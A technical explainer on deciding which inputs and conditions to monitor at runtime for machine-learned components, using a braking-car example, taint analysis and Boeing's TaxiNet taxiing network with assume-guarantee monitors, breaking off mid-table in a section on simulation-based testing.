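# Deciding Which Inputs and Conditions to Monitor for an AI Component

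## What has to be listed, and the main ways of listing it

Runtime monitoring means checking, while a machine or program is running, that the conditions its safety depends on still hold. Engineers fitted monitors to aircraft and industrial robots long before machine learning arrived. Monitoring has become more pressing since, because a component that learned its behaviour from examples can fail in conditions nobody foresaw, often while reporting high confidence.

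An AI component is the learned part of a larger system, such as a neural network that turns camera images into position estimates. A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches chosen signals during operation. When a signal crosses its limit, the monitor raises an alarm or switches the system to a fallback, which is a simpler or human-run mode. The monitor reacts only to the signals connected to it, so one that checks only engine temperature will not respond to fog. The list of signals and their limits therefore determines the most the monitor can protect against, and somebody has to write that list before the system goes into service.

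In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that could not check all the conditions they had listed. They trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing approach, and specified that it should work when the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside a standard approach cone for one runway only, the whole runway is in view, and it is clear daylight without fog or rain. Their monitor for these conditions checks only the cone, using six numbers for the aircraft's position and attitude, because the synthetic images came with no record of the weather. The researchers then added artificial fog, blur, noise and excess brightness to a set of test images. These changes did not affect position or attitude, so the monitor could not detect them, even though the listed conditions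 ruled out fog.

### Inputs, conditions and assumptions

An input is data that the AI component receives, which for a camera network means pixel values. A condition is a fact about the world or the system that safe operation depends on, whether or not the component receives it as data. Fog, for example, leaves a trace in the pixels, while road friction may hardly show in the picture at all.

The onboard sensors cannot measure some conditions, so engineers monitor a proxy, a signal they can measure instead. A car with no friction sensor might treat the road as wet whenever its windscreen wipers are on. This proxy is wrong when the rain has stopped but the road is still wet, and it is badly wrong on a dry, frosty night, when the road may be icy but the wipers are off.

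Designers list the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions under which a system or component is meant to work safely. The term comes from driving automation. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016, which mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. The European aviation regulator EASA has since adapted the idea to single AI components, as Dario and colleagues note. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a draft United Nations regulation that requires manufacturers to state the geography, road types, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic for which they intend an automated driving system. A UN vehicle standards forum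 adopted the rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The boundaries of a domain can depend on how it is described. One can define a landing system's domain by limits on position, speed and weather, or by limits on the image, such as brightness and contrast. Dario and colleagues observe that the two sets of boundaries do not always match. When they checked a public set of 12,212 training images against their own approach cone, only about 64% fell inside it, and they discarded the rest before training.

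Each entry in the domain serves as an assumption in a safety argument, meaning a statement about a component or its surroundings that the argument relies on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the purpose of monitoring as finding out whether design-time assumptions remain valid once the system is in use. Guidance on automated vehicles from the University of York adds that when they do not, the vehicle should detect the change, then either return control to a human driver or reach a state of minimum risk.

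### Working back from the accident

Many lists begin with experts writing down what they know the system needs. Others come from simulation, where engineers vary the conditions and see which ones cause problems. A more systematic method is backward propagation of requirements (unrelated to the training algorithm of the same name), in which engineers start from what must never happen and work back through the system to determine what each earlier part must satisfy.

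Take a car that brakes by itself when its camera detects an obstacle. The car must never hit the obstacle, so it must stop in the distance between them. During the reaction time *t* the car keeps its speed *v* and covers *v·t*. Once the brakes bite, it needs a further *v²/(2a)* to stop, where *a* is the deceleration that the tyres can deliver. The detector must therefore report the obstacle at a distance of at least

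*d = v·t + v²/(2a)*.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a reaction time of half a second, the first term is 10 m. On a dry road with *a* = 8 m/s², the second term is 25 m, so the detector needs a range of 35 m. On a wet road with *a* = 5 m/s², the second term grows to 40 m and the required range to 50 m. If tests show that the detector is reliable out to 45 m, its range is sufficient on the dry road but not on the wet one. Solving the same equation for speed, with *d* fixed at 45 m, gives the highest speed each surface allows.

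| Road | Deceleration *a* | Range needed at 20 m/s | Highest safe speed with a 45 m range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 m/s² | 35 m | about 23.1 m/s |
| Wet | 5 m/s² | 50 m | about 18.9 m/s |
| Icy | 1 m/s² | 210 m | 9 m/s |

Road friction and speed are now on the list, and speed has a limit that depends on friction. The engineer can also solve the equation for the grip the car needs at 20 m/s, which is enough to decelerate at 5.7 m/s² or more. This is the weakest assumption about the road, meaning the least restrictive one that still guarantees the requirement at that speed. Algorithms can compute weakest assumptions for larger systems.

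The derivation identifies only the conditions included in its model. The formula above assumes a level road, a stationary obstacle and brakes in good order, so it leaves slope, obstacle speed and brake condition off the list. On a wet road with a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and the range needed at 20 m/s rises from 50 m to about 54 m.

Each listed condition needs more than a name before it can be checked. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for five things with each one: the assumption being monitored, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event. For friction in the braking car, the assumption would be a deceleration of 5.7 m/s² at 20 m/s, and the signal might be an estimate from wheel slip. When the estimate drops to the wet-road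 value, the response is to slow to below 18.9 m/s, which takes a little over a second at a gentle 1 m/s². The deadline is hard to set because an obstacle may come into view within that second, and an alarm is useless if it comes after the last chance to brake.

Engineers have done this for ordinary machines for years. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a person. The engineers turn that requirement into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to the nearest object its laser detects. This works because the laser directly measures a quantity that the requirement depends on.

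### Following marks through the program

Taint analysis starts from the software. The analyst marks data where it enters the program, called the source, and follows the mark to see which outputs or actions the data can influence. A sensitive operation that marked data must not reach unchecked is called a sink. Security researchers developed the method to catch attacks, and *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, by Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, gives the standard account. Usually, the result of an operation is marked if either operand is, and a variable takes on the mark of whatever the program assigns to it. In the paper's small example, a program doubles a number from the user, adds five and jumps to the resulting address. The address is marked because it was computed from the user's number, so the check at the jump halts the program.

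The same method will list the signals that reach a brake. Here is a simplified program for the car above:

```
1   image  = read_camera()
2   speed  = read_wheel_speed()
3   cabin  = read_cabin_temperature()
4   gap    = detect_obstacle(image)
5   needed = speed * 0.5 + speed * speed / (2 * 8.0)
6   brake  = 0
7   if gap < needed:
8       brake = 1
9   set_heater(cabin)
10  apply_brakes(brake)
```

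Lines 1 to 3 are the sources, and each gets its own mark. The sink is line 10. The camera's mark passes to `gap` in line 4, and the wheel sensor's mark passes to `needed` in line 5. Line 7 compares the two, so the result depends on both. Line 8 then sets the brake command to 1, a constant, which carries no mark. An analyst who follows only assignments would therefore conclude that nothing influences the brakes. Schwartz and colleagues call such a missed flow undertainting. To catch it, the analyst also follows branches, so that whatever decides whether line 8 runs also marks the variable that line 8 sets. The marks from the camera and the wheel sensor then both reach line 10, while the cabin temperature's mark reaches only the heater.

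The backward direction starts at the sink, the brake command in line 10. The command takes its value from line 6 or line 8, depending on line 7, which reads `gap` and `needed`. Those two values come from lines 4 and 5, which in turn depend on the camera and the wheel sensor. The analyst never reaches the cabin temperature. Baker Effendi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies*, describe both directions as walks over one graph, along its edges or against them.

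The result also depends on whether the analyst reads the code or watches it run. If the road ahead is clear on a particular drive, line 8 never executes, so a tool that records only that drive cannot mark the assignment there. A static analysis, which reads the source code, covers every branch but also includes paths that no real drive would take.

Either way, the result is a list of the signals that can move the brakes. Friction is not on the list because it appears in the program only implicitly, in the number 8.0 in line 5, which a programmer chose on the assumption that the road would be dry. Taint analysis covers the code thoroughly but misses anything the code leaves out. Backward propagation found friction immediately, but if `detect_obstacle` also read an out-of-date map file, backward propagation would not reveal it, because the physics of stopping does not involve a map file. A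 designer needs taint analysis to learn what can influence the action, and backward propagation to learn what must be true of the world for the action to be safe.

### What changes when part of the system is learned

In the program above, line 4 is the AI component, and each method runs into trouble there.

Backward propagation has taken the requirement back to "report an obstacle at 50 m". The next step would be to work out which images allow that. For an ordinary function, an engineer would use the specification, but no such document exists here. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that the data in effect specify a learned component, and since nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs, the specification is always incomplete. Between the examples, safety depends on the hope that the component behaves smoothly.

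The concepts are also imprecise. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, give "pedestrian" as an example of a term that nobody can fully specify, so the meaning a network learns depends on what the people who labelled its training images had in mind. They cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time.

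Ferreira and colleagues apply the factory robot's rule to a car's emergency brake and find that it fails. A laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow a little. A car that stopped for everything the laser sensed would be close to useless. A camera can capture the difference, but no rule over raw pixel values expresses "do not hit the pedestrian". Dario and colleagues add that in most cases developers chose machine learning because they had no complete specification and had to use examples instead. For small networks, developers can get around the lack of a rule over raw inputs by computing a preimage, the set of all inputs for which the output lies in a given set.

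Taint analysis has a different problem with neural networks, where almost everything is connected to everything else. In ordinary code most variables are unrelated, which is why the cabin temperature dropped out. In *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to adapt program slicing, a relative of taint analysis that Mark Weiser introduced in 1981 to find the statements that can affect a chosen value. They start from the fact that almost all neurons in a network affect each of its outputs. A camera image of a thousand by a thousand pixels in three colours has three million input values, and dependency tracing would return practically all of them. Engineers call it over-tainting when so much data is marked as influenced that the marks no longer separate what matters from what doesn't. Language models have the same problem. *Agent Security is a Systems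 Problem* (2026) says that, for now, one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

Analysts of ordinary software face a milder version of this problem. When a program calls a library whose code they cannot see, they must assume either that the call has no effect or that every argument affects every result. Baker Effendi and colleagues make the second, more cautious assumption and let users remove spurious paths by describing what the library function does. With a neural network, the code can be inspected, and the paths that look spurious are real because every pixel of an input image has some influence on the output, however small.

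Zhang and colleagues respond by ranking neurons and connections according to how much they contribute to the output. They record each neuron's average behavior over the training data, measure how far it departs from that average on a given image, and then work back from the output, keeping only the neurons and connections whose contribution is large enough. A detector built on the resulting slices picked out deliberately manipulated images with a precision of 0.83 and missed none. But the method no longer guarantees that the omitted parts have no effect on the output, because it also drops small contributions, and somebody has to set the threshold. The slices also list neurons rather than conditions such as fog.

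The main difficulty for monitoring is that most of the conditions a learned component depends on are not variables in any program. Light, dirt on a lens and the make of a hospital scanner all reach the network mixed into the pixel values. Some of these conditions would never occur to a designer. The National Academies report mentions a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but has no sound connection to the task. Once a network has learned this shortcut, its correct operation depends on the ground under the animal, a condition that a designer would not find by studying the physics of the problem or the text of the program.

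Measuring such conditions separately helps, but only to a degree. The National Academies report gives the example of a car that is allowed to drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but detecting daylight and fog requires a camera and, very likely, another learned component, whose errors would carry over to the monitor.

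When there is no separate sensor, engineers resort to proxies computed from the image itself. Dario and colleagues measure each picture's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and reject the picture if any of the four is at the extremes of what the training images contained. This checks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the component's training data. It might catch the artificial fog that the position check could not. The proxy is rough, though, because networks cope with some unfamiliar images and fail on some familiar ones.

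Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that developers should specify what they can and rely on runtime monitoring to cover the rest. This is sensible advice, but it depends on the list of what to monitor, which is hardest to write for the conditions developers could not specify.

### Too short a list and too long a list

Dario and colleagues score monitors with a separate measure for each of two kinds of error. Residual hazard is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor lets through, and availability cost is the proportion of harmless images that it rejects. The same two errors arise earlier, when the designer decides what to monitor.

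In the braking car example, suppose friction is left off the list and the car is travelling at 20 m/s in the rain when it detects an obstacle 45 m ahead. The car covers 10 m before the brakes act, which leaves 35 m for braking, and it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). On ice it would hit the obstacle at 18 m/s. The software would report no fault in either case, because the program would be working as designed.

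An unnecessary entry does harm more slowly, by adding false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly rejects one good image in a hundred, and the checks err independently. With four checks the system rejects about 4% of good images, and with twenty about 18%. Each of these rejections triggers a needless fallback, in which the car slows or an inattentive driver has to take over. People who receive many false alarms stop responding to them, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload among the ways a monitor can fail, along with stale information and wrong thresholds. Tailoring the checks to the task may not reduce false alarms, since Ferreira and colleagues report that monitors built on knowledge of a particular application seem to produce more of them than general ones.

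They see more promise in using the hazard analysis to decide when a check needs to be active. Earlier work they cite found that a learned obstacle detector's errors endangered a car only at certain combinations of speed and distance. The braking formula gives the same result. At 5 m/s on a wet road, the car stops within 5 m, so a detector that fails only beyond that distance does no harm, and an alarm about the rain would be false.

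## An aircraft taxiing network: working back from the edge of the taxiway

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A camera photographs the pavement, and for each picture the network outputs the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. An ordinary controller uses these two numbers to steer, and the cycle repeats as the aircraft moves.

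For the braking car, an engineer could find the weakest assumption about the road by solving one equation. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, used an algorithm to find the weakest assumption about TaxiNet's outputs. The algorithm starts from two safety properties that their industry partner supplied. The aircraft must never be more than 8 m from the centre line, because beyond that it has left the taxiway. Its heading must never be more than 35 degrees off, because it is hard to steer back from a sharper angle.

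### Leaving out the camera and the network

Engineers often prove such properties by model checking, in which a program explores every state that a finite model can reach and looks for one that violates the property. This approach does not work for TaxiNet because nobody can write an accurate model of a camera in every kind of light, and the network has too many parameters for the tools to handle. The researchers therefore left out the camera and the network and analysed only the controller and the aircraft's movement.

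Assume-guarantee reasoning makes this legitimate. The analyst proves that one part of a system is safe under an assumption about the rest, and then checks separately that the rest satisfies the assumption. Let *M₁* be the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, *M₂* the camera and the network, *P* the safety property and *A* the assumption. The rule is:

*if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.*

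Many choices of *A* would work in the first half of the rule, including "the network is always exactly right", which no network meets. The weakest assumption is more useful because a network meets it if and only if the complete system is safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that their algorithm produces this assumption.

They could not prove the second half, that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, so they propose checking it during operation. A runtime monitor compares the network's outputs with the assumption and stops the automatic system at the first violation.

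### A model small enough to follow by hand

The simplest version of the model divides both the distance from the centre line and the heading into three bands. The centre band reaches 2.7 m to either side, and the left and right bands run from there to the edge at 8 m. For heading, "straight" covers about 11.7 degrees either way, and "pointing left" and "pointing right" extend from there to 35 degrees. The network can therefore output nine combinations of position and heading, and the controller maps each to one of three commands.

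| Reported distance band | Pointing left | Straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The model of movement is just as simple. A turn changes the heading by one band. If the aircraft then points to one side, it shifts one distance band in that direction. If it shifts past the outer band, it has left the taxiway, and if it turns left while already pointing left, it has exceeded 35 degrees. The model enters an error state in both cases.

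The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight. The researchers first assumed perfect estimates and confirmed that the model never reached the error state, so any danger had to come from wrong estimates. Then they assumed that the network might report anything at any moment.

### Carrying the error backward

Suppose the aircraft is in the right band, pointing right, and the network wrongly estimates "centre, straight". The controller then commands "go straight" and the aircraft rolls off the taxiway. The network can't prevent this once it has given that estimate, so the algorithm also treats the moment just after the estimate as an error. The algorithm stops there, because a better estimate would have produced a left turn and kept the aircraft on the taxiway.

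Păsăreanu and colleagues adapted the algorithm from one that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002 for ordinary software. It has six steps:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the dynamics, with the error state included.
2. Hide every signal that the monitor will not receive, such as the steering commands.
3. Carry the error label backward over every move that the network cannot prevent. These are the hidden moves and the changes in the aircraft's true position. The label stops at an estimate, because there the network could have reported something else.
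4. Make the result deterministic. When several true positions are possible after the same observations, merge them into one state, and label that state an error if any of its members is one.
5. Add a harmless end state for sequences that cannot occur in the model, so that the assumption does not restrict them.
6. Delete the error state and every transition into it.

The treatment of true positions in step 3 is new. The network receives camera images from whatever position the aircraft is in, so the assumption may restrict only the network's estimates.

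The following table gives the result for the three-band model when both true and estimated positions are visible. It has seven rows because the aircraft can never be in the left band pointing right or in the right band pointing left.

| True position | Commands that keep the aircraft safe | Safe estimates, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | any | 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | go straight, turn right | 6 |
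| Centre, pointing right | go straight, turn left | 6 |
| Left, straight | go straight, turn right | 6 |
| Right, straight | go straight, turn left | 6 |
| Left, pointing left | turn right | 3 |
| Right, pointing right | turn left | 3 |

In the centre, pointing straight, the aircraft can survive any single estimate, however wrong. At the edge, pointing outward, only one command saves it.

### One requirement in numbers

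Păsăreanu and colleagues translate such rows back into metres and degrees to get local requirements, which apply to one image at a time. The last row of the table becomes the following. If the aircraft is truly between 2.7 and 8 m to the right and points between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right, the network must report one of these:

- a distance within 2.7 m of the line, and a heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right;
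- a distance between 2.7 and 8 m to the right, and a heading within about 11.7 degrees of straight;
- a distance between 2.7 and 8 m to the right, and a heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right.

Only the last of these is correct. The requirement tolerates the other two because the controller answers all three with "turn left".

The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its danger. Suppose an aircraft is 3 m to the right and pointing 12 degrees to the right. If the network reports 7.9 m and 0 degrees, it is wrong by almost 5 m and 12 degrees, but the controller still turns left and the aircraft is safe. If it reports 2.5 m and 11.5 degrees, it is wrong by only half a metre and half a degree, but both values fall in the next band, so the controller goes straight and, in the model, the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

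*Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a set of conference slides by Pasareanu, gives TaxiNet's mean errors as 1.185 for distance and 7.86 for heading. These are modest beside bands 5.4 m and 23 degrees wide, but a designer cannot tell from them how often an error changes the command at the edge of the taxiway. A designer can learn this from a local requirement, and developers can test a network against it with single labelled images. The industry partner was using these requirements to help decide what to demand of the network.

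Such a small error is dangerous in the example partly because the model treats every position in a band alike and moves the aircraft a whole band at each step. A real aircraft 3 m from the line would not leave the taxiway that quickly. Narrower bands reduce this effect.

### Fewer signals make a stricter monitor

A monitor cannot use the table above because the table requires the aircraft's true position, and an aircraft that had it would not need TaxiNet. The researchers therefore ran the algorithm again with the true position hidden. This produced an assumption only about sequences of estimates, which a monitor can check in service.

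They also prove that, in general, if one monitor receives only some of the signals that another receives, the better-informed monitor permits every sequence of events that the first permits, but not the other way round. The reason is in step 4. With fewer signals, more true positions fit the same observations, and one dangerous position among them is enough to rule out the estimate. Removing signals therefore makes the assumption stricter and can leave it empty, meaning that no sequence of estimates would justify letting the system run.

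In the TaxiNet model, however, the monitor loses nothing when the true position is hidden. It starts from a known position, and each estimate determines the command, which determines the next position. The monitor can therefore track the aircraft by dead reckoning, computing its position from the starting point and the moves made since. The monitor sizes in the paper fit this explanation. With *n* distance bands there are 3*n* positions, two of which cannot occur, and the monitor has exactly 3*n* − 2 states in every case.

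| Distance bands | States in the model of controller and dynamics | States in the monitor | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The monitors are small enough to run on almost any hardware. The time needed to compute them grows much faster than their size. On a laptop, going from 51 bands to 101 multiplied the time by 28. Adding speed, wind or tyre grip to the model would each multiply the number of states again, and Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that large models could become a problem.

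Dead reckoning works only because the aircraft in the model always does what the controller commands. If a gust can swing the nose one band to the left or right whenever the aircraft ends a move pointing straight, a "centre, straight" estimate leaves three possible headings. After a second such estimate, the aircraft might be at the left edge pointing left or at the right edge pointing right. A left turn would lead to failure in the first case, a right turn in the second, and going straight in both. The monitor must therefore stop the system at the third estimate, whatever the network outputs, and must stop it at least as early for every other opening sequence of estimates.

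A monitor that also received the true position could let the same aircraft taxi through the gusts indefinitely, because every position still has at least one safe command. If the monitor's only starting information were that the aircraft was at one edge and pointing outward, but not which edge, it could permit no commands, which is the empty case.

A designer choosing signals can run the algorithm once for each candidate set and compare the resulting monitors. This may be the most useful part of the method for the designer, because the comparison would show how much an additional position sensor would improve the monitor before anyone fitted it.

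### How often the monitor would stop the aircraft

A monitor that stopped every aircraft immediately would also be safe, so the researchers estimated how often theirs would intervene. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from the industry partner and counted how often it estimated each band for each true band. They entered these frequencies into PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a model. In the PRISM model, the monitored system never broke either safety property. This checks the algorithm but is not independent evidence about a real aircraft, since the model contains the same controller and dynamics.

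The probability of an alarm approached 1 as the run grew longer, but it rose much more slowly for the more accurate of the two networks tested. Some rise is unavoidable, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an alarm per estimate becomes about a 63% chance over a thousand estimates.

The monitor code in the paper includes one set of error frequencies, and they are high. When the aircraft was in the left band, the network placed it in the centre 68% of the time. When the aircraft was pointing straight, the network reported it as pointing left 30% of the time. With these frequencies applied across the seven positions, the chance of an alarm is about 8% by the second estimate and about 49% by the tenth.

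Most of the early alarms follow the same sequence. The network misreads a straight heading as pointing left, and the controller makes a needless right turn. The aircraft is then in the right band, pointing right, where only a left turn is safe, but about a quarter of the time the network's next estimate does not lead to one. In the model, each of these alarms is justified because the aircraft would otherwise have left the taxiway. Looser limits would not help, so the developers would need a better network or a finer model.

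### Where the guarantee stops

Păsăreanu and colleagues call their guarantee strong rather than probabilistic, which is fair within the model. The pessimistic view covers every possible error by the network, so nobody has to list causes such as fog, glare or skid marks beforehand. The guarantee holds for a real aircraft only if the models of the controller and dynamics are right.

If the camera froze and the network reported "centre, straight" for ever, the monitor would permit that sequence, whatever the aircraft's true position. The model leaves out gusts, so in it an aircraft that starts straight and goes straight stays on the line. On a real taxiway, a crosswind or an underinflated tyre would gradually push the aircraft to the side, and the monitor would raise no alarm. If the model had included gusts, the same method would have produced a monitor that forbids the sequence.

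The starting position matters as much. The monitor assumes that the aircraft begins in the centre, pointing straight, so it accepts any first estimate. If the aircraft begins in the right-hand band, a bad first estimate could send it off the taxiway without triggering an alarm.

The controller may also differ from the one in the model. A public benchmark also called TaxiNet, whose network may not be Boeing's, uses a camera on the wing of a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s. *SAVER* (2024) gives the benchmark's steering angle as −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*, where *p* is the estimated distance from the line and *θ* the estimated heading. With an estimated heading of 10 degrees, the steering angle is −8.1 degrees at an estimated distance of 5 m and about −7.4 degrees at 4 m. A change in either estimate changes the steering, so the estimates no longer fall into three groups within which the steering is the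 same. Păsăreanu and colleagues believe that their approach extends to models with continuous movement, but they demonstrate it only on the discrete one.

The model also leaves out what happens after the alarm. At 5 m/s and 20 degrees off the line, an aircraft drifts sideways at 1.7 m/s. If it is 6 m from the centre when the monitor raises the alarm, the pilot has a little over a second before the aircraft reaches the edge. The assumption defines which estimates are unacceptable, but the designer still has to work out whether the fallback can act in time.

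### Which conditions cause the bad estimates

The assumption's main gap, as a guide to which conditions to monitor, is that it covers only the network's outputs. It identifies a dangerous estimate but not the weather or light that produced it. An alarm therefore comes only after the network has gone wrong, and it doesn't help anyone decide when to avoid using the network.

Three of the same researchers helped to fill part of this gap in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025). The team split the Boeing images into bright and dark sets and measured the network on each. The network identified the correct heading band in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The team then computed the probability that an unmonitored aircraft, nearly always starting centred and straight, would stray too far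 from the line during two stretches of 20 steps each.

| Light during the two stretches | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure doesn't match the network's performance on either bright or dark taxiways. An engineer who had only that figure would conclude that the network was poor everywhere, when it was fairly good in bright light.

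These results also suggest where the monitor's alarms came from. In Watson and colleagues' counts for an aircraft that is centred and pointing straight, the network misread the heading as pointing to one particular side 44 times in bright images and 621 times in dark ones. These misreadings make up about 30% of the images counted, which matches the rate given in the monitor's code for the network reporting a straight heading as pointing left. If the two papers used the same images, as seems likely, darkness caused more than nine in ten of the misreadings that start the most common path to an alarm.

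Light level therefore belongs on the list of conditions to monitor for TaxiNet, though the backward analysis alone would not have identified it. Watson and colleagues assume that a domain expert names the conditions and supplies a set of images for each. Images from any condition the expert does not name stay pooled with the rest, which is one reason other researchers have used simulation to learn monitors for the same network.

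They also point out that assume-guarantee methods in general cannot measure how unsafe a system is if its network does not meet the assumption. TaxiNet does not meet it, so a designer who wanted to know whether the aircraft was safe enough on a bright day without a monitor would need the probabilities.

### How often published guarantees mention perception

The TaxiNet work at least states explicitly what the network must do. To examine how common this is, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software controls a physical process. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and assigned one or more labels to each.

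Safety was the most frequent guarantee, with 27% of the labels. More than half of the assumption labels (53.8%) concerned modelling, such as simplifications of the system or the degree of trust in the model. Sensing and perception together received 8.5%. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety claims than of those supporting performance or feasibility claims, although a missed obstacle is an obvious way for a safety claim to fail. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout.

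Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees, like TaxiNet's, hold only from a stated set of starting positions. They recommend that researchers state the limits on sensor noise, delay and missed detections that their guarantees depend on, and show how the results change as those limits loosen.

The percentages are rough. The researchers labelled the assumptions by hand and double-checked only a sample of 10 to 20%. They warn that their broad label for abstraction may have included some assumptions about perception, and that their search probably over-represented work on modelling and verification. Some papers may have left out assumptions for lack of space. Even so, a designer who adopts a published guarantee should expect to have to work out what it requires of the camera.

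### Later versions of the method

Later work mostly replaces the requirement that the network never make a dangerous error with a statement of how often it may make one. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the 2023 TaxiNet paper, built a monitor that restricts steering commands. They tested it with a simulated wheeled robot on a taxiway, using 5,500 images. Their model includes a small chance that wind or a faulty actuator sends the vehicle the wrong way.

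The monitor uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a single estimate into a set of possible positions. Labelled images that the network has not trained on determine how large the set must be to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The monitor allows a command only if it is safe for every position in the set. This is the rule from step 4 of the algorithm, but the possible positions come from the current picture and the network's known error rates, so the monitor does not need dead reckoning or a known starting point.

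Here too, there was a trade-off between safety and availability. When the researchers raised the required probability from 95% to 99% and 99.5%, the sets grew and the vehicle left the taxiway less often, but it got stuck more often because no command was safe for every position in the set. At 95% it completed more runs than a vehicle with a simpler monitor that treated the estimates as correct, but at the higher settings it often completed fewer.

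Conformal prediction requires future images to be statistically similar to the calibration images. A guarantee based on images from a bright day would be too strong at dusk, so the light level is again a condition to monitor. The monitor also reduces this similarity, because it changes where the vehicle goes and therefore which images the camera takes. Scarbro and colleagues leave a proof covering this effect for future work.

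*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets the error limits separately for each region of the system's states. This suits a network like TaxiNet, whose distance estimates were right 96% of the time in the centre band and 32% of the time in the left one. A single limit for the whole taxiway would have to be wide enough for the worst region, so it would restrict the aircraft needlessly in the best one.

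Pasareanu's slides describe a check on the network's internal signals, with rules learned from images on which the network had made mistakes. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed. If the check failed a set number of times, the system would stop and could hand control to the pilot. The check can react to a suspicious image even when the network's estimate looks plausible, so it might complement the assumption-based monitor. However, it relies on recorded mistakes and isn't guaranteed to catch new ones.

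Another approach includes the camera in the analysis by modeling its images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes earlier work by Katz and others, who trained an image generator on flight simulator pictures and used it in place of the camera, with two extra inputs for how pictures vary at the same position. The analysis then covers the whole loop from picture to steering, but its result depends on the generator reproducing everything about real images that affects the network. The 2026 paper compares its own image model with held-out pictures for both aircraft taxiing and emergency braking, but verifies safety only for braking.

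## The same taxiing network: finding by simulation which conditions matter

Watson and colleagues could find that TaxiNet does worse in the dark only because someone had already sorted the images into bright and dark. With a flight simulator, engineers can vary light, weather and position together and see when the aircraft goes off course. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) learned a monitor for TaxiNet from simulated runs. They treated the network as a black box, using no information about its structure or training images, and judged it by where the aircraft went. They argue that engineers can usually state what a system must do, but not every environment in which it will succeed.

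The simulation relies mainly on two open-source tools. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes with ranges and probabilities instead of fixed values. In slides for the same tutorial, Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021) describe a badly parked car in a few lines, giving it a random angle, and Scenic then generates as many versions of the scene as the engineer wants. VerifAI, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) introduced in *VERIFAI*, picks values from such a description, runs each case in a simulator, checks the result against a safety rule and records it in a table.

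### What the researchers chose to vary

The scenario program for TaxiNet came from an earlier study with Boeing, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020). Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images the network was trained on, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. The program varied six things.

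| Condition | Range in the program | Effect on TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm | good in the late morning, consistent failure in the early morning |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy | dark cloud was worse than clear sky at 8 am, but better at 2 pm |
| Rain | none in two-thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% | not among the large effects |
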